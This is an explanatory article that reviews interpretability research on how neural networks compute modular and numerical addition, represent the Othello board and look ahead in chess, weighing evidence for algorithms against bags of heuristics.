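Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they did not isolate the computation that turns two helices into one, and only suggest that the model uses trigonometric identities. They also say that Clock could be one of several methods the model combines. Patching in the helix for the sum worked less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model likely uses a modified algorithm. They also note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B have different activity patterns from those in GPT-J. The most detailed case for Clock comes from GPT-J and the most detailed case for heuristics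 from a Llama model, so differences between the models may explain some of the disagreement.

### Clock and Pizza in small networks

The idea of adding by rotation came from networks trained on a single task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and eventually answered almost all the others correctly too.

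The network places each number on circles with five different frequencies. For a frequency w, it then combines the two positions as in the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. At the correct answer all five waves peak together. Elsewhere they partly cancel.

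Nanda and colleagues could test this account much more strictly than anyone has tested Clock in a language model. They replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change. Its predictions got much worse when any of the five frequencies was removed from the output scores, and improved when everything else was removed.

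Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave Clock its name and described a rival. Clock has to multiply properties of the two inputs, and attention can do that. In a network whose attention weights are fixed, multiplication is harder to come by. Such a network averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in, hence the name Pizza. The score for a candidate c becomes

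|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the same as in Clock. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which makes no difference in a Clock network. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but their sum is different, so the midpoint of an opposite pair can't be used to work out the answer. The network compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. A network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

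McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one in that range on both lists.

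This needs a modulus with suitable factors, but Zhong and colleagues used 59, which is prime. A neuron that follows a wave can still pick out a loose group of answers. With frequency 5 modulo 59, a wave that peaks at 10 is almost as high at 22 and 57, because 12 steps make almost exactly one full cycle. It is slightly lower at 34 and 45. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. They prove that whenever a first-layer neuron of this kind is active, it favours a group that contains the correct answer. The groups for different frequencies overlap at that answer, and the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

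They tested the description on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has factors, the networks favoured frequencies that produce exact groups. The approximate theorem thus describes what the neurons compute together, but not whether a network does this by multiplying or by averaging.

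*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares the first layers of hundreds of trained networks and finds the supposed Clock and Pizza designs almost indistinguishable. In one of these networks, a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the neurons carried the average of the two points, as in Pizza. The paper concludes that the pure Clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

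Both results bear on the language models. We would expect a helix for each number and a helix for the sum whether a model rotates, averages or does something in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark have shown that the models add with circular representations. Calling the method "Clock" is a further claim about the third step, which they could not isolate. McCracken's procedure also looks similar to the example of 226 − 68, in which three loose rules about the answer were enough to single out 158. It consists of loose rules, one per neuron, whose effects add up to an algorithm that works for every pair of inputs.

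### How Llama combines the two numbers

The study by Feucht and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap. It found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six and August to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It also found evidence against a more direct method, in which Llama would rotate August six places to February on the period-12 circle it uses to represent months. The result is already present at the last token after layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. The circles in layer 18 have periods that suit base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10.

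Patching in both directions supports this order. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered February, and across such patches it was about as accurate as on ordinary month questions. When they copied activity from month questions into an addition prompt, Llama's answers distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. Even for month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore arise when it converts a correct sum to a month. This pattern would be expected from a general addition component whose output a later step can convert wrongly, but not from separate associations for each month and interval.

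The 28 neurons that do much of the adding fall into groups, each with its own period. When the problem is to find the time four hours after 18:00, the vectors that one group adds to the running state combine into a single direction that gives the position of 22 on that group's circle. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for this mechanism among learned features instead of neurons and found 87 matching features. Ablating them cut accuracy on additions from about 94% to 30.6%, so the finding does not depend on treating the neuron as the basic unit.

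A Llama neuron has two input patterns, and its activation is the product of the two responses. In questions about hours, months and weekdays, 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the starting point with one pattern and to the interval with the other. In one of them, the first response is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the interval leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. This neuron fits the definition of a heuristic, but it could also help compute the trigonometric identity. Multiplying a wave in one number, a, by a wave in the other, b, gives a term like cos(wa) cos(wb), which the identity requires. Feucht and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. The separation between the two patterns is less clear in plain additions, where all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both patterns.

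### From a wave to a rule

A simplified calculation makes the overlap precise. Suppose a model has formed the helix for 95 and scores each candidate answer s as Nanda's network does, by summing cos(2π(s − 95)/T) over the four periods T.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
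| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The correct answer, 95, has the highest score, followed by 85 and 105, which tie. The immediate neighbours, 94 and 96, score much lower. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern, with 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers 10 too low and 27.9% 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether a failure to carry explained the answers that were 10 too low, and found no sign that it did. The sum of waves gives 195 the same score as 95, 4.00, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods, so only the straight part of the helix can separate the two. The same ambiguity may contribute to the extra 100 that Llama sometimes added in the patching experiments.

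One neuron in this model takes as its input the wave with period 10, cos(2π(s − 95)/10), where s is the sum of the two numbers in the prompt. It becomes active only when the input exceeds 0.9. The input is 1 for sums that end in 5, 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and lower for all others, so the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 5. If the vector it adds favours answers that end in 5, the neuron exactly implements the heuristic "result ends in 5".

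Even a much lower threshold would not change the label. With a threshold of 0, the neuron is active for sums that end in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, but most strongly for those that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues' sorting procedure looks only at the prompts with the strongest response, so it would still find a complete match. In the same way, it would label a wave with period 2 as a rule about odd and even results, and a wave with period 100 as a rule about a range. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that tracks (x + y) mod 10, a formula that describes a position on a circle and a last digit equally well. The paper notes that the heuristics study had already found neurons of this type.

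The two accounts therefore conflict much less than their titles suggest. In both, the models do not simply look up stored sums, a small share of the late neurons does most of the computation, and many partial contributions add up to the answer. Finding neurons that behave like heuristics is no evidence against an algorithm, because an algorithm built from waves would also produce such neurons. By the same reasoning, finding rule-like neurons in a chess network would not show that it doesn't plan. The accounts still disagree about the step before, where the models combine the two numbers either by one method that holds for all numbers or by many associations that each cover part of the range.

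One way to narrow this down is to measure a neuron's input before the threshold, which the maps in the heuristics study do not show. If the input is already high for sums ending in 5 and flat for all others, it must contain waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2½ as well as 10, 5 and 2. A neuron that responds to the helix should have a smooth input without the 3⅓ and 2½ waves. The most common periods in GPT-J's important neurons are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which favours the helix. A similar test for range neurons is whether the Llama3-8B neuron that is active for differences between 150 and 180 also responds between 50 and 80, as it should if a wave with period 100 drives it. If it doesn't, it needs a contribution from the linear part of the helix or a separate rule.

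An intervention could test whether the code is the same for all numbers. If it is, rotating the state by 36° on the circle with period 10, and adjusting the other circles to match, should raise the answer by 1 in every sum. If this worked for only some sums, that would suggest separate associations. Feucht and colleagues did a similar experiment. They used probes trained on plain additions to change the hidden sum in questions about months, and the answers shifted to the intended month. However, they had to amplify the steering signal, which may have overridden other mechanisms.

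The most direct test would substitute the trigonometric identity for the neurons that combine the two numbers, using the same coefficients for every pair. Nanda and colleagues came close to this in their small network and lost no accuracy. The nearest equivalent in GPT-J kept about 75% of performance, but it fitted each neuron separately and already included the sum among the terms of the fit. Until someone runs a more direct test on GPT-J, the model may be using either an algorithm with some supplementary rules or a well-organised bag of heuristics.

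The conclusion may also differ between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) identified the directions in a late layer that they could use to change a model's answer, then used only the 11 most wave-like ones. These recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B, but 23% in Gemma4-12B, a newer model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

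## Othello-GPT and the rules behind its board model

The other 2024 study that popularised the phrase "bag of heuristics" examined Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts which moves are legal next in a game of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's only input is the list of squares played so far (E3, D3 and so on), so it has to compute who owns each disc.

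In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of Othello-GPT, one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. Most later studies, including the one from 2024, examine the random-game network. Neither version was rewarded for winning. In random games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so looking ahead would not improve it.

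Othello-GPT is therefore only indirectly relevant to planning. It has to work out the current position from the moves already played, whereas a planner has to work out the position a candidate move would lead to. Both tasks require knowing how a move changes the board. Studying the network can show how a transformer stores and applies that knowledge, but not whether a transformer would apply it to moves that haven't been played.

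### A board that researchers can read and edit

The random-game network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network. Memorising games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any games that open on C4, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

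Researchers could at first read the board from Othello-GPT's activity only with non-linear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes also work if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of as black, white or empty. From the middle layers on, these probes classified about 99% of squares correctly.

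Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's internal board by adding a vector to the running state at every layer, for example to turn one disc from "yours" to "mine". They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 mistakes per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses the board information that the probes find.

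Othello-GPT also seems to have only one linear copy of the board information. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) erased the directions that a probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did no better than chance. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from all of them, so the board model is not specific to one design.

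### Rules for a few squares at a time

The 2024 study examined how the network computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square is empty if it hasn't yet appeared in the list of moves. Attention heads in the first layer pass this information along, and a probe applied after them can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy, according to Nanda and colleagues.

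Ownership is harder to determine because a disc can change colour many times. The study's main example uses four squares in a line from the edge of the board, A4, B4, C4 and D4. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the study, traces this rule through the first two layers: if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are filled, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The opponent is the player who has just taken A4, often to capture discs along that line.

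One neuron in the first layer activates when A4 is the latest move. Another activates if B4 has not been played before A4, which it detects because three attention heads carry information about earlier moves. In the second layer, neuron L1N421 receives a positive signal from the A4 neuron and a stronger negative one from the B4 neuron. When L1N421 is active, it adds a vector that moves all three squares towards "theirs".

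The rule closely fits the definition of a heuristic. It is sometimes wrong, because a disc on A4 may have captured along a different line. In 13 of 50 games, B4 and C4 did not both belong to the opponent after A4 was played. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty and L1N421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were filled but at least one disc belonged to the player to move, and the neuron pushed in the wrong direction. Later layers compensated for the error, usually after a delay.

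However, the note estimates that this rule accounts for only 20 to 25% of one change in the network's label for C4, at one move of one game. It is a conjecture that many similar rules account for the rest. The study supports this by observing that labels for individual squares often switch back and forth from layer to layer, as they would if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

The evidence about legal moves is broader. A move is legal if an empty square lies next to a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. For a corner square, the line can run in three directions and contain one to six of the opponent's discs, which gives 18 patterns. The study counts 1,036 such patterns for the whole board, although 76 belong to the four central squares, which are never empty.

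The researchers looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal is present. They found 610 neurons that do this almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. (F1 combines the share of a neuron's activations that are correct with the share of relevant cases in which it activates.) Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 (of eight, numbered from 0) cover 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rises to 90.6% with neurons of every kind and an F1 threshold of 0.9.

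Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there apparently suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this evens out the probabilities, since training on random games rewards a uniform prediction. They also found "clock neurons", which respond to the number of moves played more than to the moves themselves. These could help the model predict moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal late.

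The pattern neurons are weaker support for the deflationary view than the A4 rule is. They are nearly exact, and an ordinary program for finding legal moves would also check each square in each direction for the same patterns. A transformer can make all these checks at once, with different neurons for different squares, so an exact procedure would look much like this inside the network. (Whether a list of rules with a short description counts as an algorithm is a separate question.) The researchers could not rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm. They also warned that Othello-GPT may be far larger than its task requires, with room for many special rules that a smaller network might have to replace with something more general.

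### Removing and replacing the rules

Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 study, used decision trees to test how much the rules matter together, which an average effect of 1.5% per neuron doesn't show. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activity from the answers to a short series of questions, such as whether E2 is empty and whether D1 is the opponent's. With at most four questions in a row, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they replaced such neurons with their trees, layer by layer, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing the same neurons with their average activity made accuracy drop sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

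In a finer experiment, the researchers tested whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero, then compared the results in positions where only that pattern was present with those where only the second was. The table gives the averages for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, where the method worked best.

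| Effect on the legal move | Ablated pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly do some of what their labels describe. But in about two thirds of the cases where the move should have depended on the ablated neurons, it kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms. The neurons were also less specific than expected from their trees, since removing them also lowered the probability of the other pattern, by half as much on average.

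Those results concern the step from board to legal moves. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) examined the step from moves to board, using capture rules more precise than the A4 rule. Each specifies a square, a direction and a number of discs that must change owner, whereas the A4 rule ignores who owned the discs. Maar compared neurons' average activation when such a rule was true with their average activation when it was false. A large enough difference suggests that a neuron's activation is positive when the rule holds and negative otherwise, but this alone would not show that the neuron computes the capture.

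According to Singh and colleagues, Maar found circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not consist of local rules. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, which hints at something similar. When they subtracted this "flipped" feature for one disc, the network's predictions largely matched a board on which the disc had kept its old colour. Mistakes fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. Editing the disc's owner directly had a stronger effect. The board model may therefore combine local rules with a more general way of passing captures forward.

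### Sixty moves and eight layers

Othello-GPT can't track the board by updating it one move at a time. Which discs a move captures depends on who owns them, which depends on all the captures before, so a full game takes up to 60 updates in sequence. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the current and previous moves. If the network completes its board for move 20 in layer 5, it can use that board to calculate move 21 in layer 6 at the earliest, and then move 22 in layer 7 at the earliest. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating this way would need as many layers as the longest game has moves.

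With eight layers, the network has to reconstruct most of the game's history in parallel, from information available early. The A4 rule works this way. The first attention heads compute which squares are filled, and filled squares next to a new disc are often captures. The rule uses these facts to make a quick guess, which the remaining layers can correct. Given the architecture, a collection of such partial rules may be close to the best available method. If so, finding one in the network would be weak evidence about whether training favours heuristics over general procedures when both are possible.

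The architecture also explains why the rules are tied to particular squares. Othello-GPT's tokens are moves, so a single running state has to represent all 64 squares, and the weights that detect a capture next to A4 can't detect one next to A5. Even a general capture rule would need a separate copy for each location on the board. In Leela, a chess network whose tokens are squares, the same neurons operate on every square, so a general rule needs only one copy.

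The depth limit rules out the step-by-step method but not every exact method. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a proof that shallow transformers can in principle represent any process with a finite number of states, and Othello is such a process. The proof does not show whether ordinary training would find an exact solution in a network of this size.

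Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to use an additional shortcut. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where probes first read the whole board correctly with the layer where the network's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes matched the legal moves in an earlier layer, and this became more common as the board filled up. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal, so a network can often do well without knowing every disc's owner. But editing the board model still changed the predictions in these positions, reducing mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11, so the shortcut works alongside the board model.

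The network is also least reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that it gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than whether its top choice is legal. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A shortcut that treats empty squares as legal would produce these errors, but so would a board model that gets worse as the game goes on, and the probes do become less accurate late in the game.

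### Detours and new tasks

If a network relies on associations that cover only familiar situations, it should fail when a game takes an unusual course. Vafa and colleagues tested this using only the predictions of Li and colleagues' two networks. The compression test takes two different lists of moves that lead to the same board. The network passes if it also accepts, after one list, the continuations it accepts after the other. It accepts a move if it gives that move a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the network separates them by continuations that are legal on only one. In the detour test, the network plays out a game while the researchers replace some of its moves with random legal ones.

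| Test | Random-game network | Championship network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction (share of separating continuations found) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Valid games with no replaced moves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with 1% of moves replaced | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Valid games with 10% of moves replaced | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The compression score may underrate the championship network. Earlier moves reveal something about how strong the players are, so even an ideal predictor of human games could give different probabilities after two move sequences that lead to the same board. The detour test gives clearer evidence because it measures only whether moves are legal. A network that makes only legal moves when it chooses every move, but almost never completes a valid game when one move in ten is replaced, has learned something that depends on the usual course of play.

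But the random-game network, which has the A4 rule and the pattern neurons, is the one that passes the detour test. A bag of heuristics can therefore be robust if the training games cover enough of the possible board positions, and passing a detour test doesn't prove that a network has a unified mechanism. Random detours also lead this network only into more random games, the kind it was trained on. The championship network was tested on unfamiliar positions after training on far fewer games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of strategic play from the effect of a smaller training set.

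Vafa and colleagues found the same fragility in a transformer that learned shortest routes from taxi rides in Manhattan. The model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activity in 91% of cases. But when they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. A model can therefore do very well on its training task, and probes of it can be accurate, even if its map is poor.

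In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned Othello uses the board when it learns something new. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the game, then trained copies of it further on 100 small data sets. Each data set had 100 examples and gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A network that generalises by position should give the same label to different move orders that reach the same position, and should not systematically give the same label to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

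The network was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The second score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that their networks recover enough of the board to predict legal moves and generalise from that. They found a more extreme case in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different false law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. They say these networks behave as if they had developed heuristics for particular tasks.

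For Othello, this conclusion is stronger than the results support. Training on arbitrary labels tests which similarities a network uses to generalise from very few examples, and a network can contain a good board model without using it in that way. In the same study, Othello training improved the transformer's accuracy on natural questions about the board, from 75% to 96% for which colour had more discs and from 86% to 97% for which half of the board had more black discs. The network could use knowledge acquired from predicting legal moves for other tasks, even if that knowledge did not govern how it generalised from 100 arbitrary labels.

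*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) suggests that the board representation is less specialised than the rules that produce it. Its networks were each trained on two games with different rules. In one variant, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of turning them over, and a player may move to any square next to a disc of their own colour. The vectors that edit the board representation in ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in the variant, so the network had not learned a separate representation for each game. Where an opening was possible under two sets of rules, steering activity in the middle layers could change which rules the network applied. One board representation can thus serve more than one set of rules, though these networks were trained on both games, which would favour a shared representation.

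## Intervention studies of look-ahead in a chess network

Unlike Othello-GPT, Leela Chess Zero receives the board position as input. Its task is hard because the value of a chess move often depends on the opponent's reply and the move after that. Jenner and colleagues chose this network partly because people know how to write chess engines that look ahead, so researchers know what kind of reasoning to look for in a network.

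### A network trained on the results of search

The look-ahead experiments use Leela's network without the engine's search program. A bot that played this way on the chess site Lichess reached ratings above 2600, well above most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

Jenner and colleagues studied a network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, 24 attention heads per layer, and about 109 million weights. It scores a move using the final states of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The researchers therefore guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves, which gave them specific places to intervene.

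*Chessformer* (2026), which describes the design, explains that treating squares as tokens lets each token specialise in its own square instead of representing the whole position. The developers also built in some knowledge of chess. The input for each square records which other squares at least one type of piece could reach from it in one move, and an extra component adjusts the attention weights to suit the whole position. Newer Leela networks are larger. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) further trains one with 191 million weights, but the evidence of look-ahead that the paper draws on comes from the older, smaller network.

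Leela's training data came from games the engine played against itself. At each position, a search program explored continuations, guided by an earlier network's move probabilities and estimates of who was winning. The search returned most often to the promising moves. Training then adjusted the new network's move probabilities to match each move's share of the visits. For example, if 600 of 800 visits went to a knight sacrifice, the target for that move would be 75%.

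The network had to reproduce the results of a search in a single pass, but its training did not require it to search, so it could have learned either look-ahead or a bag of heuristics.

### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, even from human players, so Jenner and colleagues filtered for ones that were more likely to. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both players. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each move the solver has to find a probability of at least 50%, and a much weaker network with 390,000 weights gave each of them at most 10%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was more or less forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

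Activation patching also required an altered version of each position. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece other than a pawn. It kept the candidates that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's score for that move. From these, it chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The altered position therefore makes the combination fail for a reason that the weak network does not detect.

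The weak network is a proxy for simple heuristics, but it can exclude only heuristics it has learned. Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could store far more detailed patterns. A stored pattern that includes the condition "and no enemy piece guards h4" would respond to the altered board just as a calculation would. The selection therefore makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't rule out a very large bag of heuristics.

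Filtering the puzzles narrows the claim about look-ahead. In an online account of the project, Jenner and colleagues report that their first experiments, on unfiltered puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles.

### A square two moves ahead

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of each intervention by the change in the *log odds* of the winning move. If the network gives the move probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are their natural logarithm. A fall of 1.88 in the log odds divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%.

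The researchers then replaced the state of one square at one layer with its state from the altered board. In early layers, the altered square necessarily had the largest effect, because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In late layers, the largest effect came from the square where the winning move lands, because the network computes the move's score partly from that square's state. Between these stages, the most important square was usually the target of the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. The largest reduction from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

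In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the alteration is on h6. The important information is first at h6, then at h4 and finally at g6. If the network only matched a pattern and scored the move, the information could go straight from h6 to g6. The look-ahead explanation predicts the route through h4. The heuristic explanation is compatible with this route, because a detector for "knight sacrifice with rook mate" might happen to collect its evidence at the mating square, but it gives no particular reason to expect this.

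Patching the square of the opponent's reply had much less effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Still, this is a gap in the case for step-by-step calculation, because later moves can depend on the reply. In the g6 puzzle, the rook gives mate only because the pawn's capture has opened the file in front of the king.

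### From the later move back to the present one

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads and found that one of them, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had by far the largest average effect. It often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's, such as from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this link was the strongest of the head's 4,096 links between squares. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, which is enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 links to zero together.

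A head that makes this connection for squares all over the board isn't a heuristic for one stored combination. It could still serve many stored combinations, if separate patterns each marked a follow-up square and the head passed that mark on. The link shows where the information moves, but not how the network identified h4 as the relevant square. Cutting the link had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so the network must often use other routes or do without this information.

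The *piece-movement heads* provide better evidence that the network works something out. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the knight's moves, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. In puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, they cut the flow of information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. If a rook would land on h4, for example, they cut the links from h4 in the rook heads. They kept the link to the rook's present square so that the network could still represent the move, but not what the rook would do afterwards.

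This lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, made little difference. So what a rook could do from h4 affects the choice of move, although no rook is there yet.

A defender of heuristics can reply that matching a stored pattern also requires checking whether lines are open, for instance whether anything stands between h4 and the king, and that the rook heads are the obvious way to check. Jenner and colleagues themselves expect these heads to have many simpler functions. But on this account, matching many different stored patterns would require the same knowledge of how pieces move, applied to pieces that haven't moved yet. That is already close to the "reusable knowledge of what leads to what" that distinguishes planning from look-ahead by association.

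The third line of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's target square, it predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12. A similar probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. However, the researchers had selected puzzles with a forced line that Leela plays correctly. In such puzzles, a network that had stored the whole combination would also encode the third move's target square, so the probe does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

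### Sacrifices and stored patterns

In a comment on the online account, the user p.b. made the most developed case for the heuristic explanation. On this view, Leela recognises *multi-move patterns*, which are positions that allow a certain tactical strike lasting several moves. The follow-up square is part of the pattern, and the network doesn't go through the positions in between.

The make-up of the puzzle set gives this some support. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, mostly because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and for L12H12 the result was reversed, with the single link mattering less than the other 4,095 combined. Part of the network therefore seems to specialise in sacrifices, and the averages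 mainly describe how the network handles those. The other experiments gave qualitatively similar results in both groups, so the third move's square matters in other positions too.

p.b. then looked for evidence in a second output of the network, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A player who picks the first move of a mating combination because they have seen the mate should also expect to win. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), p.b. tested this on composed chess problems with only one winning move. When the network chose the right first move of a forced mate, its estimated chance of winning was around 40%, however long the mate took. When it chose a wrong move, the estimate was around 30%. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles.

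This test is less decisive than it looks. The problems had not been filtered with anything like the weak network, so a right first move could be a lucky guess. Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela's estimate of its chance of winning roughly equals an average over the moves it might play, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives a winning sacrifice a 60% probability and every alternative loses, its estimate should be about 60% even if it has computed the mate. On real-game puzzles that they had filtered in the same way as Jenner and colleagues, the estimate averaged 63.0% when Leela chose the right move and 21.6% on a set of puzzles where it did not. Because Leela's estimate can be well below 100% when it chooses a winning move, the results do show that it differs from a conventional engine, which reports a certain win once it has found a forced mate.

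### Longer lines and competing lines

If Leela's look-ahead is general, the same mechanism should work for moves further ahead. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* by sorting puzzles according to where the pieces land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the g6 sacrifice. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ, and in a "122" puzzle, the third move recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. The effect of patching the third move's square was strongest in 112 puzzles, weaker in 123 puzzles and weakest in 122 puzzles.

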